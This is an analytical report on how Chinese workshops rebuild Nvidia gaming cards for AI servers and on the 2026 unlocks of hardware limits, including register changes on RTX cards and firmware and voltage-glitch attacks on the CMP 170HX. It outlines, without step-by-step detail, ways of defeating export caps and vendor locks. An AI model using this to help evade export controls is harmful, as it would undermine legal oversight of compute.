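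The RTX 2080 Ti is the simplest card to convert, because a workshop can replace its 11 one-gigabyte memory chips with two-gigabyte ones on the same board. VIK-on's early attempt was unstable, but such cards now sell on eBay. If nobody makes four-gigabyte GDDR6X chips, the 32-gigabyte RTX 4080 must use 16 two-gigabyte chips on a two-sided board, as on the RTX 4090, rather than the similar swap to larger chips that TweakTown describes.

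*China-modified Nvidia RTX 5090 with massive 96GB of memory appears on Alibaba* (Tom's Hardware, September 2026) also lists a 48GB RTX 3090 and a 32GB RTX 5080 among the cards Chinese factories have produced. WhatPSU had described the 32GB RTX 5080 as a rumour.

These smaller cards have a legal advantage over the RTX 4090. Scaling by cores and clock speed gives a TPP of about 3,100 for the RTX 4080 and about 3,600 for the RTX 5080. Both are gaming cards with a TPP below 4,800, so shops in China can sell them openly, and converters can buy as many as they can afford. The 32-billion-parameter model from the previous section takes up 19.1 gigabytes, so it doesn't fit on an ordinary RTX 4080 but fits easily on a converted one.

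### Pallets of gaming cards

Chinese factories began rebuilding RTX 4090s after the 2023 rule. Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090* describes leaked photographs of several pallets of the cards. Manli, MSI and AFOX already made RTX 4090s with two-slot blower coolers, but these had become almost impossible to find in China, so the factories built their own.

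The same thing happened with the next generation. In spring 2025, small Chinese AI companies and wealthy hobbyists were buying the capped RTX 5090D with unofficial blower coolers. About six weeks later, sellers on Goofish, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, were offering a blower card called "RTX 5090 32G D7 Turbo" that apparently used the uncapped chip (TechPowerUp, June 3, 2025).

An early video of an RTX 5090 production line circulated on Bilibili, a Chinese video site. According to Wccftech, workers first test each card, then move its processor and memory to a large custom board. Wccftech wrote that the company running the line had "probably" converted thousands of cards. TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of Geforce RTX 5090 cards* describes some of this work as automated.

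This kind of conversion changes only the shape and cooling of an RTX 5090. The card keeps the same processor and 32 gigabytes of memory, so it gains no capability. As with the RTX 4090, the two-slot format lets a server hold about twice as many cards, and the blower pushes their heat out of the back of the case.

### The October 2026 video

In late October 2026, the Hong Kong review site HKEPC published footage from inside another such operation. *Potajemne nagranie pokazuje, dlaczego zniknęły karty GeForce RTX 5090. Chciwa prowizorka* (Spider's Web, 2026) reports dozens of RTX 5090s on the workbenches, including expensive ASUS ROG Astral models. *China* (Schräer, 2026) describes workers taking cards out of their retail packaging, removing the coolers and unsoldering the processors and memory. Some of the cards are Nvidia's own Founders Edition, which already fits into two slots. The factory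 presumably either wanted the blower's airflow for those cards or took whatever cards it could get.

Tom's Hardware estimated that thousands of cards are converted every day, according to Fox and Lion's *Chinese Factories Convert RTX 5090 Graphics Cards for AI* (2026), a short summary of the Tom's Hardware report. Fox and Lion cautions that the estimate is based on the leaked footage.

That is a weak basis for a daily figure. A video can show how many cards are in a room, but not how many leave it each day or how many other factories exist. If "thousands" means 2,000 a day, the work would occupy 500 people on eight-hour shifts at the two hours per card that the repair shop in the Gamers Nexus film needed, though a production line with special machines should be faster. That rate would produce 730,000 cards a year. For comparison, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia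 GPUs in a single year* takes its total from one report. Factories may have reached 2,000 cards a day for a short time, but it is hard to believe they sustained that for a year. It is much safer to conclude that they converted thousands of cards in total.

### Is this why the RTX 5090 is so expensive?

Nvidia launched the RTX 5090 at $1,999. By September 14, 2026, the cheapest one in the United States cost more than $5,000, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (2026). Six weeks later, Tangermann found prices well above $10,000 (*Leaked Video Shows China Taking Apart Thousands of RTX 5090s*, 2026).

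Tangermann and Spider's Web suggest only that the Chinese factories may be one reason for the price rise. Supply is another. Fox and Lion's summary mentions a report that Nvidia had stopped making the card. Nvidia denies this, but Jeff Fisher, a senior vice president, acknowledged in October that supply was "constrained". Nobody can tell how much each cause contributed without knowing how many RTX 5090s Nvidia makes and how many the factories buy.

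### An RTX 5090 with 96 gigabytes

A 96-gigabyte RTX 5090 is technically plausible. The processor has 512 data wires for memory, enough to connect 16 chips on one side of the board or 32 in a clamshell layout, with paired chips on opposite sides. Using 32 three-gigabyte chips would give the card 96 gigabytes. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card with the same chip design, already has that much memory.

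In September 2026, Shenzhen Suqiao Intelligent Technology, a Chinese manufacturer, offered an RTX 5090 with 96 GB of memory on Alibaba for $3,888. Tom's Hardware noted that this was 35% less than the price of an ordinary RTX 5090 in the United States. It was also less than the Chinese price of an ordinary RTX 5090 with a blower. Yet to make the card, the seller would have to buy an RTX 5090 for its processor, replace the two-gigabyte memory chips with 32 larger ones and pay for a new board. At $41 per gigabyte, the offer was even cheaper than a converted RTX 4080. The price may have been a placeholder to attract enquiries, or the card may not match its description. Gerke, in *RTX 5090 mit 96 GB in China aufgetaucht*, also thought the price and specifications raised questions.

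In the November offer, a seller on Goofish advertised a complete PC containing a 96-gigabyte RTX 5090, for business customers only, according to HardverFokusz's *96 GB memóriás RTX 5090 tűnt fel Kínában* (2026). The processor's code, GB202-300-A1, is that of the RTX 5090, and a date code points to August 2025. The description lists 16 Samsung memory chips of three gigabytes each. These total only 48 gigabytes, so either there are 16 more on the other side of the board or the card has half the advertised memory.

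VIK-on thinks the card is really based on an RTX PRO 6000 Max-Q, a lower-power version of the 96-gigabyte workstation card. This would explain where the board and a suitable BIOS came from. But HardverFokusz puts the price of that workstation card at 16,500 euros or more, and nobody would take a working one apart to make a cheaper product. A workstation card with a dead processor would make more sense as a donor. Repairers could replace the processor with one from an RTX 5090 and keep the rest, though this is speculation. Counting the active SMs would at least show which processor is on the board, since the RTX PRO 6000 has 188 and the RTX 5090 has 170.

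Two sellers advertised the card, and Nvidia's own range includes a board with this much memory, but nobody is known to have tested either seller's card independently. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 128 GB GPU Spotted* reported an even larger 128-gigabyte version for $13,200, which would need 32 four-gigabyte chips. Tom's Hardware counts that report among the "absurd rumors".

### Used A100s, and some with too many cores

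The trade also includes used A100s and H100s that Chinese companies rebuilt for inference after Beijing's crackdown on the H20. These boards are less reliable than new ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese firms turn to used Nvidia GPUs following Beijing H20 crackdown*. One reader commented that large technology companies wouldn't buy them because they need large quantities and support. A reader comment is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with TechPowerUp's report on who buys blower cards.

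The strangest goods on this market are A100s with more working cores than Nvidia ever advertised. Tom's Hardware compared their specifications, taken from sellers' screenshots, with those of the retail card:

| | Retail A100 | Unusual A100, 40 GB | Unusual A100, 96 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMs | 108 | 124 | 124 |
| 16-bit computing rate (trillion operations per second) | 312 | 358 | over 320 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 40 or 80 | 40 | 96 |
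| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 1,560 or 1,940 | 1,560 | 2,160 |

Sellers on eBay asked $18,000 to $19,800 for the 96-gigabyte version. If someone had made these cards by enabling the SMs that Nvidia disables, this would be the most important reversal on record. Tom's Hardware said the cards might have been secretly modified, but that they could also be engineering samples or a special order for one customer.

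The evidence suggests that the cards are engineering samples. The board has three power connectors where the retail card has one, and readers pointed out jumpers and exposed points for measuring voltages, which engineers use when testing a design. The device identity in the screenshots matches variants called GRID A100A and A100B, and one reader reported that the cards don't work with every Nvidia driver. The memory is a better clue, because the 96-gigabyte version uses six stacks and the retail A100 uses five. These stacks sit in the same package as the processor, where a repair shop can't simply solder on another. Anyone converting a card would also have needed a chip with at least 124 of its 128 SMs working. Some doubt remains because the number of texture units in the screenshots doesn't fit the chip.

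### One converted card or one H20?

For a time, the H20 was the legal alternative to a converted card for buyers in China. The table compares one H20 with a 48-gigabyte RTX 4090 and an RTX 5090 on a server board. The 16-bit rates are for calculations that keep running totals in 32 bits, as is usual for language models. This halves the speed of the gaming cards but not of the H20.

| | RTX 4090, 48 GB | RTX 5090 with blower | H20 |
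|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit computing rate (trillion operations per second) | 661 | 838 | 296 |
| 16-bit computing rate, 32-bit totals | 165 | 210 | 148 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 48 | 32 | 96 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 1,008 | 1,792 | 4,000 |
| Fastest link to other cards (gigabytes per second) | 64 (PCIe) | 128 (PCIe) | 900 (NVLink) |
| Power limit (watts) | 450 | 575 | 400 |
| Price | $3,320 | about $5,300 | $12,000 |

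The RTX 5090 price of 35,999 yuan comes from a listing on JD, a large Chinese online shop, according to TweakTown's *Popular Chinese retailer JD briefly listed banned RTX 5090*. The H20 price dates from early 2024, so the comparison is rough.

A single H20 is better for conversation than a single RTX 5090 or converted RTX 4090. Assuming 16-bit arithmetic at peak speeds, the 32-billion-parameter model in 4-bit form would take 5.8 seconds on the H20 to process a prompt of 8,000 tokens and generate an answer of 500, compared with 7.8 seconds on the RTX 5090 and 12.6 on the converted RTX 4090. The H20 is the slowest at processing the prompt, by a second or less, but it generates the answer several times as fast as the RTX 4090.

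The result changes when the buyer has a fixed budget, because one H20 costs as much as about three and a half converted RTX 4090s. Together, those cards process prompts four times as fast as the H20 at 16-bit precision, so they are the better purchase for generating images, sorting large numbers of documents, or running separate copies of a small model.

The H20 is the better choice for a model that needs many cards. DeepSeek-V3 fits into one server with eight H20s. Holding its parameters alone would take 14 converted RTX 4090s, with one gigabyte left over for all the users' conversations, or 21 ordinary RTX 5090s. The RTX cards would have to exchange data over PCIe at every layer.

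### Where the processors come from

The RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 both exceed the export threshold of 4,800. Chinese shops sold the RTX 4090 lawfully for about a year before the 2023 rule took effect, so some of the cards that workshops convert are old stock. Nvidia launched the RTX 5090 in January 2025, when the rule was already in force, so every uncapped RTX 5090 in a mainland factory was smuggled unless US officials approved some shipments. Wccftech judged the cards listed on JD "most likely smuggled", and the shop soon removed the listing.

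The capped RTX 5090D was a legal source of similar processors until supplies faltered in April 2025. BenchLife, cited by TechPowerUp, reported that the new US licence requirement applied to chips with at least 1,400 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The RTX 5090D is above that figure and the V2 is just below it, which supports the view that Nvidia cut the V2's memory to stay under this unpublished limit.

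In August 2025, US authorities arrested two Chinese nationals in California for allegedly smuggling GPUs worth tens of millions of dollars. In China, Gamers Nexus found middlemen who connect buyers with suppliers of restricted chips, and repair shops that salvage processors from dead boards. The middlemen make it hard to trace where the finished cards go, and some may leave China again. Liu reported in Tom's Hardware that a US retailer was selling a blower RTX 5090 for $5,999, though it's unclear who built it.

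### What the trade adds to China's computing

Rebuilding a card moves its processor from a gaming PC or a smuggled shipment into a server. This adds no computing power, though extra memory makes the processor useful for larger models. Reselling an A100 within China doesn't add computing power either. The country's total grows when new processors cross the border or when repairs save processors that would have been scrapped.

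According to a 2025 report cited by Tom's Hardware, less than 20% of Chinese AI data-centre capacity was in use, but operators need 70% to 75% to make a profit. Some operators were selling their 48-gigabyte RTX 4090Ds to repay loans.

The size of the RTX 5090 trade therefore matters more than the skill of the people soldering the cards, and estimates of it vary widely. By TPP, 5,000 cards equal about 2,100 H100s, roughly the size of the cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3. At 2,000 cards a day for a year, the total would equal about 310,000 H100s. In either case, the cards would lack NVLink and so be much less capable of training a large model than the equivalent number of H100s.

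## Which limits were reversed and which held

Workshops that rebuild gaming cards don't change the processor's own limits. In 2026, however, researchers and hobbyists removed limits inside the processors of Nvidia's ordinary RTX gaming cards and a discontinued cryptocurrency-mining card. Nvidia had set both limits to stop cheap products from competing with expensive ones, not to comply with export rules. But these products share chip designs with some of the export-capped chips, and the limits on both may work in similar ways.

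### The half-speed limit on gaming cards

A tensor core multiplying 16-bit numbers can keep the running total in 16 or 32 bits. Most training uses 32-bit totals because rounding errors build up in shorter ones. On gaming cards, Nvidia runs the 32-bit mode at half the speed of the 16-bit mode. Workstation cards built on the same chips, such as the RTX A6000, run it at full speed, as TechSpot points out, so the hardware is capable of it. Nvidia's own specifications show the halved rate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked*.

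In October 2026, three open-source projects lifted the limit, one each for the RTX 20, 30 and 40 series. A register setting controlled the speed, and the modders changed it without rewriting the BIOS or altering Nvidia's driver. The table combines results from TechSpot and Harper's *Modders Unlock GeForce RTX 20, 30 And 40 GPUs* (2026). Rates are in trillions of operations per second, for 16-bit numbers with 32-bit totals.

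| Card | Before | After | Gain | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 165.6 | 331.6 | 100% | Peak instruction rate |
| RTX 4090 | – | – | 12% to 34% | Matrix multiplication |
| RTX 3090 Ti | 87.5 | 157.4 | 80% | Matrix multiplication |
| RTX 3090 | 73.0 | 122.8 | 68% | Matrix multiplication |
| RTX 2080 Ti | 59.9 | 111 | 85% | Probably peak instruction rate |
| RTX 2080 Ti | – | – | 36% to 64% | Matrix multiplication |

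The RTX 4090's doubled figure is the rate at which its tensor cores can execute instructions, ignoring the time needed to fetch data. The gain of 12% to 34% comes from an independent owner who multiplied actual matrices. Before anyone had lifted the limit, main-horse measured 170 trillion operations per second on a converted RTX 4090, slightly above its rating, so the limit was then what held the card back. A gain of 12% to 34% would raise that to between 190 and 230 trillion. Something else must keep it from getting closer to 331.6 trillion, most likely power, since the modders left the card's power management in place and tensor cores draw a lot of current at full speed.

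The RTX 3090 Ti's 80% gain is for BF16, a 16-bit format common in training. The older FP16 format gained only 35% on the same card.

Reading a prompt becomes 14% to 36% faster, according to TechSpot. For the 2,000-token prompt and 70-billion-parameter model used earlier, that would cut the time on a 48-gigabyte RTX 4090 from 1.7 seconds to 1.3–1.5 seconds. Generating the answer takes about as long as before because it depends on memory bandwidth. Image generation and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on new examples) should benefit most.

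### Why the export score does not move

The unlock leaves the RTX 4090's TPP at 5,285, because the export rule counts only a chip's highest-scoring kind of operation. With 16-bit totals, the card already performed 330.3 trillion operations per second, and the unlock only lets the slower mode catch up. (Taken literally, 331.6 × 16 is 5,306, but the extra 0.4% probably means that the test card ran slightly above its rated clock speed.)

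The TPP formula has a gap because it measures a chip in its fastest mode, while developers train mostly in a mode that Nvidia had slowed by half on gaming cards. The RTX 4090 was therefore weaker for training than its score suggested, and owners can now recover some of the difference without changing the score.

The capped RTX 4090D uses the RTX 4090's chip design and probably has the same half-speed limit on operations with 32-bit totals. Lifting that limit would raise its peak rate for these operations from about 147 to 294 trillion per second but leave its TPP at 4,707. No published test of a 4090D has turned up. Even if lifting the limit worked, it would not reverse the export cap, because the 14 missing SMs would still be disabled.

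### A mining card with an A100 inside

Nvidia launched the CMP 170HX on September 1, 2021, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX 8 GB*. The card was for mining Ethereum, a cryptocurrency whose calculations needed little besides fast memory. It uses the A100's chip design, the GA100, with 70 of its 128 SMs active. Nvidia sold it with 8 or 10 gigabytes of usable memory, a very slow PCIe connection and no NVLink.

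Nvidia also slowed the instruction that multiplies and adds 32-bit numbers in a single step. *All GB/s without FLOPS*, a hobbyist's review with tests from October 2023, measured 0.39 trillion operations per second with this instruction, about 1/32 of the 12.6 trillion that the card's 70 streaming multiprocessors should reach at full speed. Separate additions and multiplications ran normally. The reviewer changed two lines of a fluid simulation to avoid the slow instruction, and the program became more than three times as fast, reaching 90% of an A100's speed. This was a workaround, and the reviewer thought that removing the limits themselves was unlikely because Nvidia signs the firmware.

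The limits on the CMP 170HX held for less than three years. In June 2026 Jon Pry, a researcher at Arizona State University, published a paper on how to remove most of them with software alone, as reported in King of Computer Media's *Best-value modded AI card appears! NVIDIA CMP 170HX mining card cracked* (2026). In November Kate, a hardware researcher, went further, as described in *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card* (2026). Both used flaws in the card's start-up protection, and Kate informed Nvidia before publishing.

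The table shows the 8-gigabyte version at each stage, with rates in trillions of operations per second. The figures after the software unlock come mainly from tests of eight rented cards in July 2026, which a user posted in *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum.

| | As sold | Software unlock | Hardware unlock | A100, 80 GB card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
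| Active SMs | 70 | 70 | about 120 to 126 | 108 |
| Usable memory (gigabytes) | 8 | 64 | 64 to 80 | 80 |
| 32-bit, general-purpose units | 0.39 | 12.6 | 22.8 | 19.5 |
| 16-bit, general-purpose units | 42 | 50 | 86 | 72 |
| 16-bit, tensor cores | about 11 | 163 to 171 | not reported | 312 |
| 8-bit, tensor cores | not reported | 44 | not reported | 624 |
| PCIe, one direction (gigabytes per second) | 0.85 | about 1 | 13 | 32 |
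| NVLink connections | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

The A100 figures are Nvidia's ratings, except for the 16-bit rate of the general-purpose units, which Kate measured. The mining card's tensor rate as sold is worked back from King of Computer Media's report of a 15-fold gain. (The same article puts the unlocked 32-bit rate at 94 trillion, which must be a mistake, since it also describes a 31-fold gain from 0.39, or about 12.)

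The software unlock completely removed the limit on 32-bit arithmetic. The measured speed of 12.6 trillion operations per second matches what 70 streaming multiprocessors (SMs) should deliver at the card's clock speed. The unlock also seems to have removed all or nearly all of the limit on 16-bit tensor arithmetic. The card reached 163 to 171 trillion operations per second, compared with a theoretical peak of 202 trillion for 70 SMs of an A100, and real programs usually fall somewhat short of the peak.

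The 8-gigabyte version of the CMP 170HX carries five memory stacks totaling 80 gigabytes, according to Ernicke's *Nvidia-Mining-GPU*. Kate could use all 80 on nine of ten cards and 64 on the tenth. The version sold with 10 gigabytes holds only about 40, which makes it the poorer choice despite its higher rating. Some early reports put it at 80, but programs hung or produced errors when they used much more than 40 (Popular AI, 2026, *NVIDIA CMP 170HX*).

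Kate's other result, which matters more for capped chips, is that her cards run with about 120 to 126 SMs. This means that 50 to 56 of the 58 SMs Nvidia had switched off still work. The other two to eight per chip are presumably defective.

Amir (2026) objected in *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* that several headlines calling the modified card faster than an A100 relied on a single benchmark. The card's 18% lead was in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, which doesn't use the tensor cores, and the tested card had 124 SMs, 15% more than an A100. The lead is therefore plausible, but it is weak evidence of the card's performance in AI work. If the tensor cores also run at the A100's speed, a card with 124 SMs would have a TPP of about 5,730, above the export threshold of 4,800, while one with 70 SMs would have a TPP of about 3,240.

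Others have repeated the result. According to Popular AI, a hobbyist who posts as NolmerPortion reported 80 gigabytes and 126 SMs after nearly 15 hours of work, but some other owners' attempts failed. Leong (2026) warns in *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU* that the change is permanent and that a mistake can ruin the card.

### What the software unlock left in place

In the July tests, the tensor cores reached only 44 trillion 8-bit operations per second. With 70 SMs at full speed they would peak at about 404 trillion, so Nvidia's limit on 8-bit tensor arithmetic was still in place. The limit probably cuts the speed to an eighth, because that would give a peak of about 50 trillion, and the shortfall from there to 44 trillion is about the same as in the 16-bit tests. Kate did not publish an 8-bit tensor result, so it is unclear whether her method removes this limit too.

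The connections between cards also stayed slow, which reduced performance when the cards had to exchange a lot of data. The eight cards together ran GLM-5.2, a mixture-of-experts model of 744 billion parameters, at 30 tokens per second. Each card held complete layers, so little data had to travel between them. The tester also divided a 72-billion-parameter model between two cards, which processed a 4,000-token prompt at 1,084 tokens per second when each card held complete layers, but at only 420 when every layer was split between them. DeepSeek avoided splitting layers on the H800 for the same reason, though the H800's links are more than a hundred times as fast.

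Part of the PCIe limit was on the circuit board, where Nvidia had left out small components that most of the data lanes need. Owners can have these soldered on. King of Computer Media reports that Pry's paper described the remaining limits as "no method found" rather than "proven unbreakable". Five months later, Kate's two cards had faster PCIe and detected 12 NVLink connections between them, the full number on an A100. She did not publish a transfer rate for those connections.

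The unlock raised the card's price almost at once. Participants in the forum thread remembered paying $150 to $200 before it and $600 on the day of the news. By August 2026 the price had passed $1,000, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX Prices Surge Past $1,000*. At $1,100 each, eight cards cost $8,800, less than the $12,000 that Nvidia reportedly asked for one H20 in 2024. Together they have nine times the H20's 16-bit computing rate and over five times its memory, but they exchange data with each other very slowly.

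### The limits side by side

The table covers the export caps, the memory limit that workshops got around, the two unlocks of 2026, and Lite Hash Rate (LHR), Nvidia's earlier limit on cryptocurrency mining. Times are counted from each product's launch and, for limits that still hold, run to early December 2026.

| Limit | Where it is enforced | Reversed? | Time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800: 8 NVLink connections instead of 12 | Unknown | No known case | 4 years so far | Weak: one search in Chinese |
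| H800: 8 NVLink connections instead of 18 | Unknown, perhaps a stored setting | No known case | 3¾ years so far | Moderate: DeepSeek and Ant Group built workarounds instead |
| H800: slow 64-bit arithmetic | Unknown | No known case | 3¾ years so far | Weak: AI developers don't need it |
| H20: missing SMs | Probably fuses | No known case | About 2½ years so far | Weak: three searches |
| H20: tensor cores at quarter rate | Unknown | No known case | About 2½ years so far | Moderate: expert users treat it as fixed |
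| RTX 4090D: 14 SMs off | Probably fuses | No known case | Nearly 3 years so far | Moderate: many owners, no report |
| RTX 4090D: restricted overclocking | Firmware and driver | Partly | Weeks | Strong: reviewers' measurements |
| RTX 5090D: lower AI rate | Firmware, driver or both | No known case | Nearly 2 years so far | Moderate: many owners, no report |
| RTX 5090D V2: 4 memory channels off | Unknown | No known case | 16 months so far | Weak: little public testing |
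| RTX 4090D: 24 GB of memory (not an export cap) | Circuit board and BIOS | Worked around, 48 GB | 6 months | Strong: cards on sale and for rent |
| RTX 20, 30 and 40: half-speed tensor mode | Registers | Yes | 4 to 8 years | Strong: tests on four models |
| CMP 170HX: slow arithmetic, most of the memory | Firmware | Yes, except 8-bit | 4¾ years | Strong: several owners' tests |
| CMP 170HX: SMs, remaining memory, NVLink | Fuses | Yes, where the parts work | 5 years | Fairly strong: repeated by other owners, except NVLink |
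| Lite Hash Rate | Driver, firmware and chip | Briefly in March 2021, worked around by May 2022 | 3 weeks, then 14 months | Strong: Nvidia confirmed the first case |

Nvidia's Lite Hash Rate (LHR) limiter first appeared on the RTX 3060 in February 2021 and halved the card's speed at mining Ethereum. Nvidia said a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the BIOS protected the limiter. Three weeks later, the company accidentally published a test driver that switched the limiter off in some configurations. Mining software brought later LHR cards to about 70% of full speed in the summer of 2021 and most models to full speed in May 2022. The software worked around the limiter, which was still there but no longer affected those programs.

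The table omits the many-core A100s that turned up on China's second-hand market. Kate has shown that an A100 chip can regain its dormant SMs, which makes it more conceivable that somebody modified those cards. But the better explanation is still that they are prototypes. A reader comment at Tom's Hardware, citing a buyer, describes them as buggy prototypes whose driver reports the wrong clock speed.

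### Does silicon hold better?

The capped chips offer some evidence that limits set in silicon hold. Nobody has documented a 4090D or H20 with restored SMs, or an A800 with its missing links restored. The only export-related limit known to have been reversed is the one on overclocking the RTX 4090D, which depended on software. Wccftech reported just before the launch, in *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090D GPU Is Now Game Ready*, that no custom model would support overclocking, but within weeks a reviewer had overclocked the card by 200 MHz.

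The mining card fits this pattern to some extent. Its firmware limits were overcome in June 2026, and its fuse limits five months later. The software unlock can be undone and costs an owner almost nothing once somebody has written it. The hardware unlock must be done card by card and requires soldering and, according to Ernicke, between one and 48 hours of repeated attempts. At NolmerPortion's 15 hours per card, modifying 2,000 cards would take one person about 15 years of full-time work, though a workshop with some practice would be much faster.

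Still, the fuse-based restrictions were bypassed, and nobody had to reverse a blown fuse to do it. Kate explains that burning additional fuses on this chip can relax restrictions as well as add them. In her view, a properly secured design would make a blown fuse always more restrictive, because its permanence would then work in the manufacturer's favour. The weakness was therefore partly a design decision, and the term "fused off" is not enough to tell whether Nvidia made the same decision on another chip.

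How long a limit lasts is also a poor measure of how secure it is. The half-speed limit was set in registers, one of the weaker places on the card, yet it lasted eight years on the RTX 2080 Ti. Judging by survival alone, an observer in September 2026 would have thought it the most secure limit of all. Perhaps few people had tried to remove it, since hardly anyone ran language models at home in 2018.

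Firmware restrictions have also become harder to bypass. Owners of cards up to the RTX 20 series can get around the BIOS signature check and then edit the BIOS freely, according to TechPowerUp. On the RTX 4090, they can only replace one manufacturer's unaltered BIOS with another's. The RTX 5090D may be a better example, since its owners have 41% more AI performance to gain, yet the October unlocks only reached the previous generation. If firmware enforces this limit, as some reports supposed, firmware alone has preserved one of the caps that owners would gain the most from removing.

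Whether a limit can be reversed seems to depend more on whether the restricted hardware is present and working than on the layer that enforces the limit. The mining card's owners regained hardware that had been intact all along, while the parts they could not recover, a few SMs on each chip and 16 gigabytes on one card in ten, seem to have been defective. The enforcement layer mainly affects how much a reversal costs, how risky it is and whether it spreads from one card to thousands.

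Nvidia had disabled all the links on the mining card, and 12 of them now show up again. The A800 uses the same chip design, the GA100, so this weakens the case that its four missing links are permanently lost. It does not show that anyone could restore them, because Nvidia may have disabled them in another way on the A800, and a server board might lack the wiring.

Nvidia's record with earlier limits is a reason to give less weight to its statement that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the government's test. According to King of Computer Media, Nvidia had also called the mining card's limits permanent and irreversible. Its assurance about the Lite Hash Rate (LHR) limiter held for three weeks.

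### The H20's second limit

The H20's published rates left it unclear whether Nvidia had quartered the tensor rate by switching off three of the four tensor cores in each SM or by slowing all four. The 2026 cases make slowing them look more likely, because they show that Nvidia had used rate limits of this kind before:

| Product | Kind of arithmetic | Fraction of full speed |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 20, 30 and 40 series | 16-bit tensor, 32-bit totals | 1/2 |
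| H20 | All tensor | 1/4 |
| CMP 170HX | 8-bit tensor | about 1/8 |
| CMP 170HX | 32-bit multiply-add | 1/32 |
| H800 plug-in card | 64-bit | about 1/32 |

Each fraction is a half, or a half of a half, and so on. That is what one would expect from a circuit that lets an instruction start only on every second, fourth or eighth opportunity. On the gaming and mining cards, the units behind the limit turned out to be intact. The H20's quarter fits the series, and an engineer designing a new cap in the few weeks available in autumn 2023 would naturally have used a control that the chip already had. (The RTX 5090D doesn't fit, since its limit is about 71% of full speed, so Nvidia must also have some finer way of doing this.)

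None of this establishes that anyone can lift the H20's limit. On the RTX cards, software on the host computer could change the value that set the limit. On the mining card, an attacker first had to defeat the start-up protection, and even then the 8-bit limit stayed in place while other limits on the same chip were lifted. Since similar limits on one chip can behave so differently, we can't predict another chip's behaviour from them.

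The H20 is also a generation newer than the GA100. It is a Hopper chip, and Hopper chips start up under a dedicated security processor that the GA100 does not have. No one has published a counterpart to Pry's flaw or Kate's on Hopper. Pry's paper does argue, according to King of Computer Media, that its findings should worry people who rely on trusted firmware to protect data on an H100 or a Blackwell chip. Nvidia might have repeated the same kind of mistake, but showing that it did would take a demonstration on a Hopper chip.

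The tensor cores are more likely than not intact, but the strength of the lock on them is not yet known.

### Other reasons why nobody has reported a reversal

Nobody has reversed the caps on the H800 and H20, perhaps because those chips mostly sit in companies' server racks, away from people who could publish the work. The CMP 170HX cost about $5,000 new, but by 2023 the *All GB/s without FLOPS* reviewer could buy one second-hand in China for $400 to $500, and the card reached people who take hardware apart and write about it. Lack of access doesn't explain why the caps on the RTX 4090D and 5090D have also held, because anyone in China could buy those cards in a shop.

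The absence of reported unlocks is even less informative because the capped chips are still fairly new. The mining card was first unlocked four and three-quarter years after its launch, and none of the capped chips is that old. The A800 is the oldest at four years, and the H20 is about half as old as the mining card was when it was unlocked.

Owners of expensive chips have more to lose, but this would deter a large company less than the owner of a single H20, for whom a ruined chip would be a $12,000 loss. A company with thousands of H20s could write off a dozen in experiments. If it then quadrupled the speed of the chips that survived, its total computing rate would rise even if it destroyed almost three out of four. Caution explains much more where the gain is too small to justify risking a working chip. Restoring an A800's links would raise their speed by 50%, with no benefit for work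 that fits on one card, and restoring the RTX 4090D's 14 SMs would add about 12% to its computing rate.

A company that restored a chip's capability might also keep quiet, since publicity would help its competitors and warn Nvidia. There is some evidence that unlocks can stay private for a while. Kate wrote that she published only after another researcher had independently found the same flaw, so at least two people knew of it before the public did. A company could quite easily hide a laboratory success, but probably not years of use in a cluster of thousands of chips, because technicians change jobs and the software would be tuned to a speed that the product isn't supposed to have.

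Finally, buyers had easier ways to get computing power. An unlocked H20 would still have only about 60% of the computing rate of an H100, and a Chinese company could rent H100s abroad or buy smuggled ones. A company able to do either had little reason to spend months attacking Nvidia's start-up protection. The amount of smuggling is disputed. At the end of November 2026, the US official Kevin Hassett said on CNN that export policy "has to be tightened up" if reports of Nvidia's latest chips reaching China were true, according to Voltgrid News' *Hassett on NVIDIA Chips for China* (2026), but those reports were unconfirmed. The evidence for renting is better, because renting was legal until that month and the US government thought it important enough to write a rule against it.

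There is no public account of anyone seriously testing the H20's lock, so the absence of unlocked H20s is better explained by the alternatives, such as renting chips abroad, than by the difficulty of the lock. This may soon change if the new rule on remote access works, because renting abroad would become harder and unlocking the H20s already in China would become more attractive.
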